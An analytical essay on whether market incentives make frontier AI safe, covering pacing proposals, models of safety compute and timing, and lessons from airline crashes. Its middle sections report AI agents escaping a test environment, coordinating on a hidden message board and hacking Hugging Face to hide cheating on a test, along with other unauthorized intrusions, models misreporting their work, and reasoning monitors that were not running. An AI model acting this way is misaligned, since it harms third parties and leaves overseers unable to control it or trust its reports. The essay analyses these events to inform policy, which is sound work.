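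Rules could also suit the company that proposes them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf, who studies political communication, also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have government authority. Karpf expects that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company's staff will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He thinks the result would look more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before it collapsed.

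Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top on safety, and that rivals copy both. He thinks even the best safety practices are inadequate, which would make this a bad trade. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

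The gap between 14 days and 60 suggests how much restraint competition allows. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. He notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell in the week after the heads of rival companies called for a slowdown. Investors can punish a company for being careful even when its leaders want to be, but they don't always prevail. Sam Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares, and Anthropic postponed its next model in the same month that it went public.

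### How much safety computing power can buy

Gan estimates what a company could gain by moving computing power into safety. The model has one company, which uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Its computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the company needs 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the top experts, which Gan calls the takeoff period.

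The danger at each moment is:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is how capable the AI is, and speed is how fast F is rising. The term h(F) is the monthly danger of having AI at capability F, and k(F) is the danger of each step up to a stronger model. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger from then on, so knowledge gained earlier reduces the danger for more of the takeoff period.

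The probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control, is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over the whole period. At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75%.

A regulator then changes the shares to minimize the probability, within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth, and no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

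If the regulator takes the extra computing power from customers and keeps the shares constant, safety research gets 14.8% and customers get 35.2%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Moving the safety work earlier lowers it to 51% with the same loss to customers. In that plan, safety research starts with more than a third of the computing power, and its share drops back to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its end point. Giving safety research a large share early takes less from customers because the company's models are still weak and its computers few. If the probability starts at 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%. H falls by nearly half in both cases.

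This calculation models regulation, because the company in it has no profit motive and the regulator decides who gives up computing power. A real company would lose sales if it served its customers less. Even the better result, a 14% risk, is far higher than most people would call sufficiently safe.

The results also depend on assumptions that nobody can check. The 75% risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut that risk to 40%. If the pause cut the risk only to 50%, the best plan paid for by customers would leave a 58% risk. If the pause cut it to 30%, the plan would leave 43%.

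Other changes matter more. The table shows the probability of catastrophe at full speed and with a constant safety share of 14.5%.

| Assumption | Full speed | More safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's main case | 75% | 58% |
| Early safety knowledge loses half its value by the end | 87% | 77% |
| A quarter of the final monthly danger remains after the takeoff period | 96% | 85% |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |

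In the last case, almost tripling the safety share has almost no effect. The main case also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, for instance because a very capable AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. Automated safety research rests on that same hope, so the model isn't independent evidence for that hope.

A longer takeoff makes the same policy work much better. If takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, and the risk at full speed is still 75%, the best plan paid for by customers leaves a 25% risk instead of 51%. This supports Amodei's view that an extra year or two would be valuable, as long as companies spend it on safety.

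Slowing capability research is the other way to find computing power for safety. In Gan's main case, allowing this as well lowers the risk by less than one percentage point. But it becomes the cheaper source if capability research uses more than 64% of the computing power. At least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. This includes free users and internal use, so the research share may be lower. Gan still concludes that the computing power for extra safety work should come from capability research, the use that a company in a race is least willing to cut.

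### Moving quickly, then pausing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that delaying superintelligence also does harm, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%.

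A better choice may be to wait while safety improves. In Bostrom's simplest model of this, the best waiting time is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is how fast safety research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. The formula gives these results:

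| Risk if launched today | Wait if risk falls 10% a year | Wait if risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Whenever waiting is worthwhile, the remaining risk at launch depends only on how fast safety improves. It is 19% in the middle column and 3.4% in the right one. Bostrom's argument implies that people alive today might reasonably accept a large risk of extinction in exchange for a chance at much longer lives, so it does not support the claim that fast development will be safe. He leaves future generations out of this calculation, and notes that his earlier work found that very long delays can be best if those generations count.

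In Bostrom's more detailed model, safety research speeds up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. He calls this a "safety windfall". He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

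This conflicts with Gan's advice to do safety work early in the takeoff period. The disagreement is mostly about how much more productive safety research becomes as models improve. In Gan's main case, its productivity stays the same. Even if it rises threefold, safety's share should still fall relative to the customers' share. The advice could reverse only if productivity rose fast enough and by more than about 3.2-fold. Bostrom's windfall might meet both conditions. Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies that a large rise has already happened. If today's models are similar enough to future dangerous ones, part of the windfall is available now, which strengthens the case for slowing down before the dangerous models exist.

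Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden jump when it ends. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause until a rival catches up, because this needs no regulator and ends by itself. But he estimates that the current leader, whoever it is, is a few months ahead. Competition also discourages such a pause, because the leader would have to hold back its most valuable product just as its rivals were about to finish theirs.

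## Whether warnings come early enough to change what companies do

If safety research is running late, a survivable accident may still push companies to slow down or spend more on safety. Market pressure often works this way. People see the harm, customers go elsewhere, insurers raise their prices and victims sue. The company responsible loses money, so it changes how it works, and its rivals may do the same to avoid similar losses.

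### What airlines learned from crashes

Commercial aviation is a good example because crashes are public and airlines compete hard. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, writes an airline's expected safety cost per flight as:

ESC(S) = e(S) + (1 − S) × D

S is the chance that the flight ends safely, e(S) is what the airline spends on prevention, and D is what a crash costs the airline. D includes the aircraft, compensation, higher insurance premiums and the revenue lost if passengers stay away. Suppose D is $1 billion, and better pilot training would cut the risk of a crash from two in 10 million flights to one in 10 million. The training saves $100 a flight on average, so the airline will buy it if it costs less than that per flight. An accident changes this calculation if it shows that crashes are more likely or more expensive than the airline thought.

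Investors punish companies for crashes, though the effect may not last. When a fatal crash raises doubts about an aircraft's structure, the manufacturer's shareholders lose $21.3 million on average, and regulation and lawsuits don't seem to explain the whole loss. Airlines' shares can fall sharply just after a crash, but Savage calls the long-term effect "seemingly limited". Passengers don't reward extra safety, because they can't tell which airline is safer than average. Airlines therefore rarely advertise their safety, and similar airlines in the same region usually have indistinguishable records.

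Flying still became much safer after the United States deregulated the airline business in 1978 and let airlines compete on price (Rose 1991, *Fear of Flying?*). A passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Among the established airlines, accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71% per departure. Competition evidently didn't make flying more dangerous overall. But the government kept regulating safety, so these figures don't show that competition alone would have kept flying safe.

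In a study of 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986, Rose found that less profitable airlines had more accidents. An operating margin 5 percentage points higher was associated with about 5% fewer accidents the following year and over 15% fewer fatal ones. The link was strongest for small and midsize airlines and may not exist for the largest. Rose suggests that the largest may differ because they can raise money more easily and regulators may watch them more closely. Stamolampros, in *Economic pressures on airlines’ safety performance*, also found that American airlines' safety was strongly associated with economic conditions such as fuel prices and stock market volatility. If AI companies behave like the smaller airlines, their precautions will be weakest when money is short.

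### When accidents teach a market anything

People in a market can learn from accidents only if the accidents happen often enough to show a pattern, leave people able to act, and can be traced to a cause.

Fatal crashes barely meet the first condition. Early studies found no link between airlines' profits and their accidents, probably because the studies covered few airlines over a few years. Rose also cites a study of 19 airlines that began flying jets after deregulation. Their passengers had a 1 in 870,000 risk of dying per flight, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines. But all the passenger deaths on the new airlines came from three accidents, each on a different airline.

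Smaller accidents provide much more information. AIN (2026), an aviation news outlet, describes a study of 32,000 insurance claims worth almost $15 billion. Ground collisions and other non-catastrophic events made up 63% of that value. Airlines can learn from these events without waiting for a disaster.

AI has plenty of small failures too, as thousands of public complaints about agents show, and people have survived all of them. But their causes are harder to trace. Crash investigators can examine wreckage and flight recorders, while the best evidence about an AI agent is usually a record of its actions and reasoning that belongs to the developer. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations into why agents misbehave, which could include retraining a model without part of its data to see whether the behavior disappears.

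### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to cheat on the test. About 700 agents, each a separate running copy of a model, took part.

The warnings started weeks before the Hugging Face breach. This timeline combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

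| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission and one using an improvised message board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but the staff on call let the test continue |
| July 5 | After agents cause an outage, the security team investigates and closes some gaps, and testing later resumes |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
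| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose AI is responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI finds that its own agents did it, tells Hugging Face and announces it |

OpenAI detected the intrusion after eight days, nearly eight weeks after the first unauthorized internet access. The people who handled the July 5 incident didn't know how the agents were communicating. OpenAI already had a system that monitored models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is an easy test to pass, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

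In this case the warnings came early enough, but OpenAI missed or dismissed them. The strong response came only after another company had suffered harm and said so publicly.

It took longer to learn why OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face than to identify them as the attackers. OpenAI first said that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations that OpenAI invited to investigate, told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could hide their cheating. They didn't need to hide it, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar behavior. For instance, one agent earned a high score by copying a program it was supposed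 to recreate.

The outside investigators had only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on July 7–13. They didn't examine the earlier incidents or OpenAI's planned fixes. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff used a freely available model instead.

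The public learned about all this only because the two companies chose to disclose it. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, points out that no frontier AI policy required the companies to tell even a government. Toner thinks lawmakers have paid too much attention to product releases and too little to what companies do with unreleased models.

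### What the warning changed

OpenAI stopped some work, isolated its test environments more strictly, and extended its monitoring to all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward agents for stopping safely when a task is impossible. This matters because no OpenAI model had solved 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

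These changes delayed training and raised computing costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Monitoring increases the computing power needed to run the models it covers by roughly 20%.

OpenAI had other reasons for the pause besides the break-in. It had found that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely serious cyberattacks, and its policy committed it to pausing in that case. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). Pressure from staff may also have contributed. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes the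 head of an AI safety nonprofit who thought more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused.

Anthropic reacted within days. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review, begun on July 23, of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations affected, and neither had noticed. The company stopped its cybersecurity tests while it investigated. When it later ran newer models through a simulation of one incident, they took harmful actions less often, but still at what Anthropic called "concerning rates". In August it said that, with its safeguards in place, it didn't need to pause its most capable models.

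Meta and Google had similar incidents. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. Google confirmed its three cases on September 18, after the press had found out. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google hadn't thought the cases required public disclosure. Irregular had mistakenly left its test systems connected to the internet, so these cases are closer to one failure at one supplier than to four independent warnings. The Hugging Face break-in was a separate failure, because the models in that case found their own way out of the test systems.

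Customers don't seem to have punished OpenAI much, since its revenue kept growing in the quarter that began in July. They had little reason to leave, because OpenAI said the incident didn't affect its products or their data. The main victim was another company, whereas an airline's crashes harm its own passengers. Customers may react more strongly when an agent harms the business that pays for it.

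Governments reacted more visibly. Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. Members of Congress stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). OpenAI therefore had political as well as commercial reasons to act, and nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed. This weakens its response as evidence that market incentives are enough.

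### Two equilibria

An argument from September 2026, addressed mainly to people who fund or do AI safety work, explains such responses with two equilibria. An equilibrium is a level that a system tends to return to after a disturbance, as a heated room returns to its thermostat setting.

The first equilibrium is the amount of safety work that companies find worthwhile for commercial reasons. If donors pay for some of that work, companies can spend less on it. In the earlier example, a company that would have spent $39 billion on safety would spend $34 billion if a charity funded $5 billion of the same research. The Hugging Face break-in raised this equilibrium by giving companies stronger commercial reasons to prevent another break-in.

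The second equilibrium concerns how aware companies, governments and the public are of the risk. When safety work falls behind, incidents become more common or more serious. People worry and demand more safety work, which reduces the incidents, and then the worry fades. On this account, more capable AI needs more safety work, and the break-in happened because OpenAI's efforts didn't keep up.

The argument divides the future into three phases:

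1. AI systems can't take over, so failures appear as incidents that people survive.
2. AI systems could take over if nobody restrained them, but good controls can still stop them. Warnings are now more likely to be attempts that a company catches internally.
3. People have handed so much over to AI systems that they depend on those systems being aligned.

By this reasoning, safety work that prevents small incidents in the first phase may be useless, because the incidents would have prompted the same work anyway. It may even do slight harm if it prevents a frightening but survivable incident that would have led to a treaty. An example is an AI system that copies itself out of a company, breaks into data centers and steals cryptocurrency before people contain it. It would therefore be better to fund political advocacy, research on how to verify treaties, and ambitious alignment research that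 companies wouldn't pay for, although controls would become very important in the second phase.

### Whether preventing small incidents does harm

A simple model shows how much the second equilibrium could offset. Suppose there would be a incidents a year if nobody worked on safety, and each unit of safety work prevents one. Society responds to each remaining incident with r units of work, and donors add x units regardless. Society's work, s, is then r × (a − s − x), and solving for s gives:

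total safety work = s + x = (r × a + x) / (1 + r)

Suppose a is 100 and r is 4. Without donors, society does 80 units of work and 20 incidents remain. If donors add 10 units, society cuts its own work to 72 units and 18 incidents remain, so the cut offsets four-fifths of the donors' work. If r is 1, it offsets half. It would offset all of the donors' work only if society's response were infinitely strong. The donors' work never does harm in this model. It could do harm only if a large incident led to something that many small ones wouldn't.

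The events of 2026 give this idea some support. Companies changed little after the sightings in May and June, but a lot after the public break-in in July. When a company fixes a problem quietly, its rivals may remain unaware of their own. If OpenAI had stopped its agents in May, Hugging Face would probably have been safe, but Anthropic might not have reviewed its records in July and found its own incidents.

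But safety work can also produce warnings. Anthropic found its incidents, including two that the victims had missed, by reading old test records. If companies had to publish the failures they caught, people could learn from near misses without anyone being harmed. This would remove much of the conflict between preventing accidents and learning from them. Companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet, so disclosure would probably require a law. Toner notes that several other industries already have rules for reporting incidents.

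The value of a warning also depends on how people respond to it. OpenAI responded to the break-in mainly with better monitoring, better isolation and more alignment training. According to the argument, controls like monitoring and isolation may prevent useful warnings later. If such controls do little good in the first phase, a warning that leads to more of them hasn't achieved much. The argument depends on warnings leading to strong government action. By December, the United States had produced investigations, bills and a voluntary accord, but no binding federal limits on frontier AI.

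Nobody knows when the second phase begins, and even on this argument it could be soon. Suppose leaving out a safeguard raises the chance of a large, survivable incident by 10 percentage points, and such an incident would cut the later risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%. Leaving it out then lowers the later risk by an average of 0.2 percentage points. But suppose there is also a 2% chance that the second phase has already begun, in which case the missing safeguard adds 10 percentage points to the risk of a takeover. That adds an average of 0.2 points of risk, which cancels the benefit. This calculation leaves out the harm from the incident itself, which could be severe if the next target is a hospital.

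The argument is therefore more convincing as advice to donors than as a reason to leave out safeguards. Donors probably do more good by paying for work that companies would neglect. But companies need practice with controls before their systems can take over. In July, OpenAI had a useful monitor but wasn't running it where it was needed, a mistake that would be more dangerous with a more capable model.

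### Why this kind of learning stops

An unrecoverable catastrophe leaves nobody to learn from it, so the record of past accidents can't directly show how likely one is. Suppose the risk has been either 0.1% or 10% a year for the past five years. In both cases, anyone able to look back sees five years without one. They have to judge the risk from smaller failures, which helps only if those failures resemble the catastrophe. OpenAI expects that future incidents may not look like this one.

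In the second phase, the warnings most likely to reach the public become rarer, because when an AI system tries to escape human control, the company either stops it internally or fails to stop it at all. A company that stops an attempt can still learn from it. But customers, insurers and rivals can react only if the company tells them, and doing so could hurt its sales.

Learning from accidents also takes time. OpenAI needed 12 weeks to get from the first unauthorized internet access to announcing its new safeguards, and some of them weren't finished. The median forecasts that Gan cites put the takeoff period at 9 to 18 months, which would leave time for only about three to six such rounds. Each would have to begin with a failure that people noticed and survived, and by the end the company would be applying its lessons to systems far more capable than the ones that had failed.

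## What AI companies have spent and done so far

AI companies' budgets and decisions since 2023 provide some evidence both for and against the view that markets are enough to make AI safe. Spending heavily on safety and holding back products that fail the companies' tests would support that view. Fixing only the problems customers notice and dropping precautions that put a company behind its rivals would count against it.

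### What the companies spend

AI companies rarely disclose how much they spend on safety. *Safety Research & Resources*, an entry in an online reference work, estimates that the world spent $250–400 million a year on safety research in 2024–25. Governments account for about $160 million of that and two grantmakers for $15–20 million. The remaining $70–225 million covers everyone else, including the companies, whose spending is marked "Undisclosed". The estimate is therefore weakest on company spending, which matters most for the claim that market incentives are sufficient.

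Even the figures for grantmakers are doubtful. The entry gives about $10 million a year for Open Philanthropy, a large private funder of AI safety, but in February 2025 it said it expected to spend about $40 million on a single round of technical safety grants.

Figures for individual companies are incomplete. Anthropic's estimate of 6% of its research computing power covers a single week, and the extra 20% that OpenAI's monitoring requires covers only one safeguard. Google DeepMind has no separate budget line for safety research, according to *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*. Its parent company, Alphabet, decides DeepMind's funding internally, which probably makes the money steadier but harder for outsiders to check.

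The number of people working on AI safety has grown a lot. According to Alexander, Amodei told an interviewer in July 2017 that OpenAI's safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. *Safety Spending at Scale*, from the same reference work, puts the number of safety researchers worldwide at 2,500–3,500.

### The ratio of 1 to 250

People often cite an estimate that the world spends about $250 on making AI more capable for every $1 on making it safe. They usually don't say who made the estimate or what it counts, so its origin is unclear.

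The reference work's own figures can produce such a ratio. *Safety Spending at Scale* gives a ratio of 1 to 100 and treats $5–10 billion a year as five to ten times current safety spending, which implies about $1 billion for safety and $100 billion for capabilities. But *Safety Research & Resources* puts safety spending at no more than $400 million, which would make the ratio 1 to 250. With its lower figure of $250 million, the ratio is 1 to 400. The popular figure may not have come from this calculation, but the ratio can vary fourfold depending on which estimate of safety spending is used.

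The other figure in the ratio is just as uncertain. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, or about $1.4 trillion a year. Much of that will pay for data centers that serve customers, not for research.

| Counted as safety | Counted as capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 billion | 1 to 100 |
| $400 million | $100 billion | 1 to 250 |
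| $400 million | $1.4 trillion a year on scaling AI | 1 to 3,500 |
| 6% of Anthropic's research computing power | The other 94% | 1 to 16 |

Many estimates of AI safety spending start from grants because funders publish them. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, for instance, refines earlier estimates with grant data. This method works well for charities, but it misses what companies spend internally on salaries and computing power.

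The answer also depends on what counts as safety, so a critic and a company spokesperson could honestly report different ratios from the same accounts. A hypothetical company might spend $10 billion on research, including $100 million on studying whether models have hidden goals, $500 million on security and monitoring, and $1.4 billion on training models to follow instructions and stop cheating. If only the first item counts, the ratio of safety spending to other research spending is 1 to 99. Adding security and monitoring makes it about 1 to 16, and adding the training makes it 1 to 4.

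For the same reason, nobody can say precisely how much safety work is commercially useful. Governments and grantmakers, which don't sell AI, pay for 44–72% of the total in *Safety Research & Resources*, so at most 28–56% comes from companies that might profit from the results. But the source of funding is a poor guide to what the work achieves, because when a government institute finds that a model cheats, the model's developer can use the finding to improve the product.

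Under the broad definition, most safety work is probably commercially useful, because teaching models to do what customers ask is part of making any product. The narrow definition mainly covers work that addresses catastrophic risk. Some work is commercially useful and also addresses catastrophic risk. For example, Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A stolen model could help terrorists or a competitor.

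These figures can't show whether spending is sufficient, since a small budget might be enough for an easy problem. They also give little sign that safety research is catching up with capabilities research. *Safety Research & Resources* puts annual growth at 25% or more for safety research and 30–40% for capabilities research. At 25% and 35%, the ratio of capabilities research to safety research would double in about nine years.

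### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders.

OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded because it was fixed at a fifth of the company's 2023 computing power. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would average about 5% of the total over the four years.

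People who spoke to Fortune in May 2024 said OpenAI didn't keep even that promise. They said the team never got close to its share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Commercial pressure is the most likely reason for the broken promise. ChatGPT had become very popular, and OpenAI couldn't use the team's chips to serve customers or train its next model. Customers couldn't see what the team received, so OpenAI lost no sales by breaking the promise. Office politics may also have played a part, since Sutskever had joined a failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. OpenAI probably made the promise out of conscience, although the promise also helped it recruit. Regulation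 explains very little, because no law required OpenAI to have the team.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In 2023, Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and committed to pausing if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It released a third version on February 24, 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented this version as a way to reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, says the new version dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitments to pause.

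Anthropic's main justification was that the risk depends on what every frontier developer does. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarizes the argument that if Anthropic slowed down to put safeguards in place and others didn't, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would then lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". Anthropic also argued that the old policy created perverse incentives. A company that must adopt expensive safeguards once its model crosses a threshold has a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it.

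The company gave up a precaution on the ground that its rivals wouldn't match it, which is what theories of racing predict. This is strong evidence against relying on one careful company to hold back alone. But it doesn't show whether the company acted out of greed or conscience. A company that cared only about profit would want to keep up with its rivals, and so would one that believed the world was safer with it in the lead.

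California's transparency law may also have mattered. Before it, a company that broke a voluntary safety promise risked mainly embarrassment. A lawyer might now advise a company to promise less, though there is no evidence that Anthropic changed its policy for this reason.

In the same month, Anthropic stuck to a different commitment despite serious consequences. It refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that President Trump responded by directing federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War labeled the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September.

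Conscience is a better explanation for this refusal than fear of the government, which would have led Anthropic to give in, the safer choice. Perhaps the company also wanted to keep staff and customers who admire its principles. Anthropic could refuse alone because turning down a contract doesn't slow its research, whereas a pause does. That may be why it treated the two commitments so differently.

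### The model OpenAI didn't release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorized scope and the other testing whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

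This is the best recent example for people who trust the market. OpenAI found the faults before any customer did and gave up a product that was expected to work much better without human help.

However, commercial motives can explain most of the decision. Users complain most often about agents that do more than anyone asked, and a business can't rely on an agent that misreports its own work. Both faults make it risky to leave an agent unattended, and OpenAI would have been selling this one to work unattended.

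Canceling the model was also fairly cheap. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before, so customers still had something new to buy. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $110 million a day. If the canceled model would have raised that by 10%, six weeks without it cost the company about $460 million, or less than 5% of a quarter's revenue. A company willing to lose that much to avoid a bad product might still be unwilling to give up a year's lead to avoid a small chance of catastrophe.

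OpenAI also had good political reasons to look careful, which may have contributed to the decision. The decision came two months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face and one day before it signed the White House Accord. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in terms of the test results. Those results would have raised commercial, regulatory and ethical concerns, so it's impossible to tell from this case which of them motivated OpenAI.

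In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit but argues that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. The objection is strongest for models whose faults wouldn't hurt sales. Canceling a release also doesn't by itself stop a company from using a model internally.

In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. That is plausible, given the canceled model and the training it paused over the summer. But the company released two flagship models in less than three months, so any slowdown has been modest. OpenAI also had a reason to say this, since regulators and worried employees would like to hear it.

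### Resignations

Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and quit in September. The State of AI reports that he thinks the safety work there is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. Alexander writes that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit his job by early October, calling OpenAI's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

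Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although this could have cost him $2 million. Conscience best explains why he would risk that much money to be free to warn people. He has since given talks to current employees, and told Mills that people at the companies keep asking themselves, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?"

Resignations are weaker evidence about the companies than about the people who resign, because a few departures can't show what most employees think, and those who leave are probably more worried than those who stay. But insiders know things that customers don't, and Coxon's account of sincere work under pressure from competitors matches the reason Anthropic gave for changing its policy.

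Public resignations could improve safety or worsen it. In the race to the top, skilled people reward careful companies by working for them, so a public resignation should discourage carelessness. But if the most worried employees leave, the people who remain will object less. Suppose 30 of the 100 people who review a new model would vote to delay it, and 20 of those 30 resign. Even though nobody has changed their mind, the share in favor of a delay falls from 30% to 12.5%.

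### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic began selling shares to the public on November 19, 2026. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, it raised more than $81 billion in the largest such sale ever, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. The shares opened 34% above the offer price.

Anthropic described the dangers of its business in unusual detail in its October prospectus, where about 90 of the roughly 300 pages cover risks. The company admitted that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already got around them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Nolan adds that Claude models increasingly do Anthropic's research, including safety research, so misaligned models could undermine that work. Models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure alignment "may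 decline as a result". It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

These warnings deserve more weight than warnings in a blog post because a company can be held legally liable for what it tells investors. But this liability also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, since investors are more likely to sue over a risk the company left out. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic wrote much less about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

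Investors bought the shares anyway, which wasn't necessarily reckless. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. If that happened, Anthropic's shares would be worthless, but so would government bonds, gold and cash. The risk lowers the expected value of every investment by the same 10%, so it gives the investor no reason to choose a different one. Investors have a financial reason to sell a company's shares over lawsuits or lost customers, but almost none to sell them because the company makes extinction more likely.

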